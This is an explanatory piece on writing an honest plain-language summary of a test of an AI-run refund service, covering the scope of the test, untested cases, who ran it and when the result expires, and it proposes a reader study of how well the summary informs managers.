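> We sent the refund service 2,000 simulated requests from accounts that had closed at least a day earlier. It made no payments in the 1,988 cases that finished. The other 12 timed out without giving a result. We did not test suspended accounts, or accounts that close while a refund is in progress, and the service could still pay those wrongly. Our own staff ran the test, and nobody outside the company has repeated it. This result is out of date if we have released a newer version or changed the AI models, their instructions, their permissions or the accounts database. Our supplier can also change one of the models without telling us.

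The title names a specific behaviour and version instead of making a broad claim such as "Our refunds are safe". Even a reader who sees only the title will not assume that the test covered refund amounts or store credit.

The result appears as counts because they show the size of the test without any statistics. The record's upper limit of 0.15 percent belongs in the next layer with its assumptions, because a short summary has no room to explain them and the figure would look more certain than it is without them.

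The summary lists the time-outs separately, as the record does. The untested cases come immediately after the result, so a reader who stops halfway has seen both. The sentence about wrong payments states the consequence because a non-specialist may not realise that "not tested" means "might fail".

"Our own staff" sounds less impressive than "our quality assurance team", but it is easier to interpret because it makes clear that the people who ran the test work for the company that benefits from a good result.

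The version number comes first among the expiry conditions because it is the only one readers can check themselves. The shop should display the current version beside the summary and withdraw the summary whenever it makes one of the other changes. This summary went out of date when the shop launched release 3.3. The summary's last sentence mentions a change that the shop might not know about. This may worry some readers, but without it they would assume that the shop controls every part of the service.

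The summary leaves out the temperature, the test software and the bill of materials. An engineer would need all of them to repeat the test, but they would not help a manager decide which refunds to check.

The shop should test the summary on people like that manager before using it. It could show one group the summary and another a seal, then ask both whether a refund needs a manual check while the customer is closing her account. The correct answer is yes. If 60 percent of people would answer correctly after seeing the seal and 80 percent after reading the summary, the shop would need about 80 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The test also needs a case that the evidence covers, such as an account that closed a month ago, because otherwise a summary that frightened people into checking every refund would get a perfect score.
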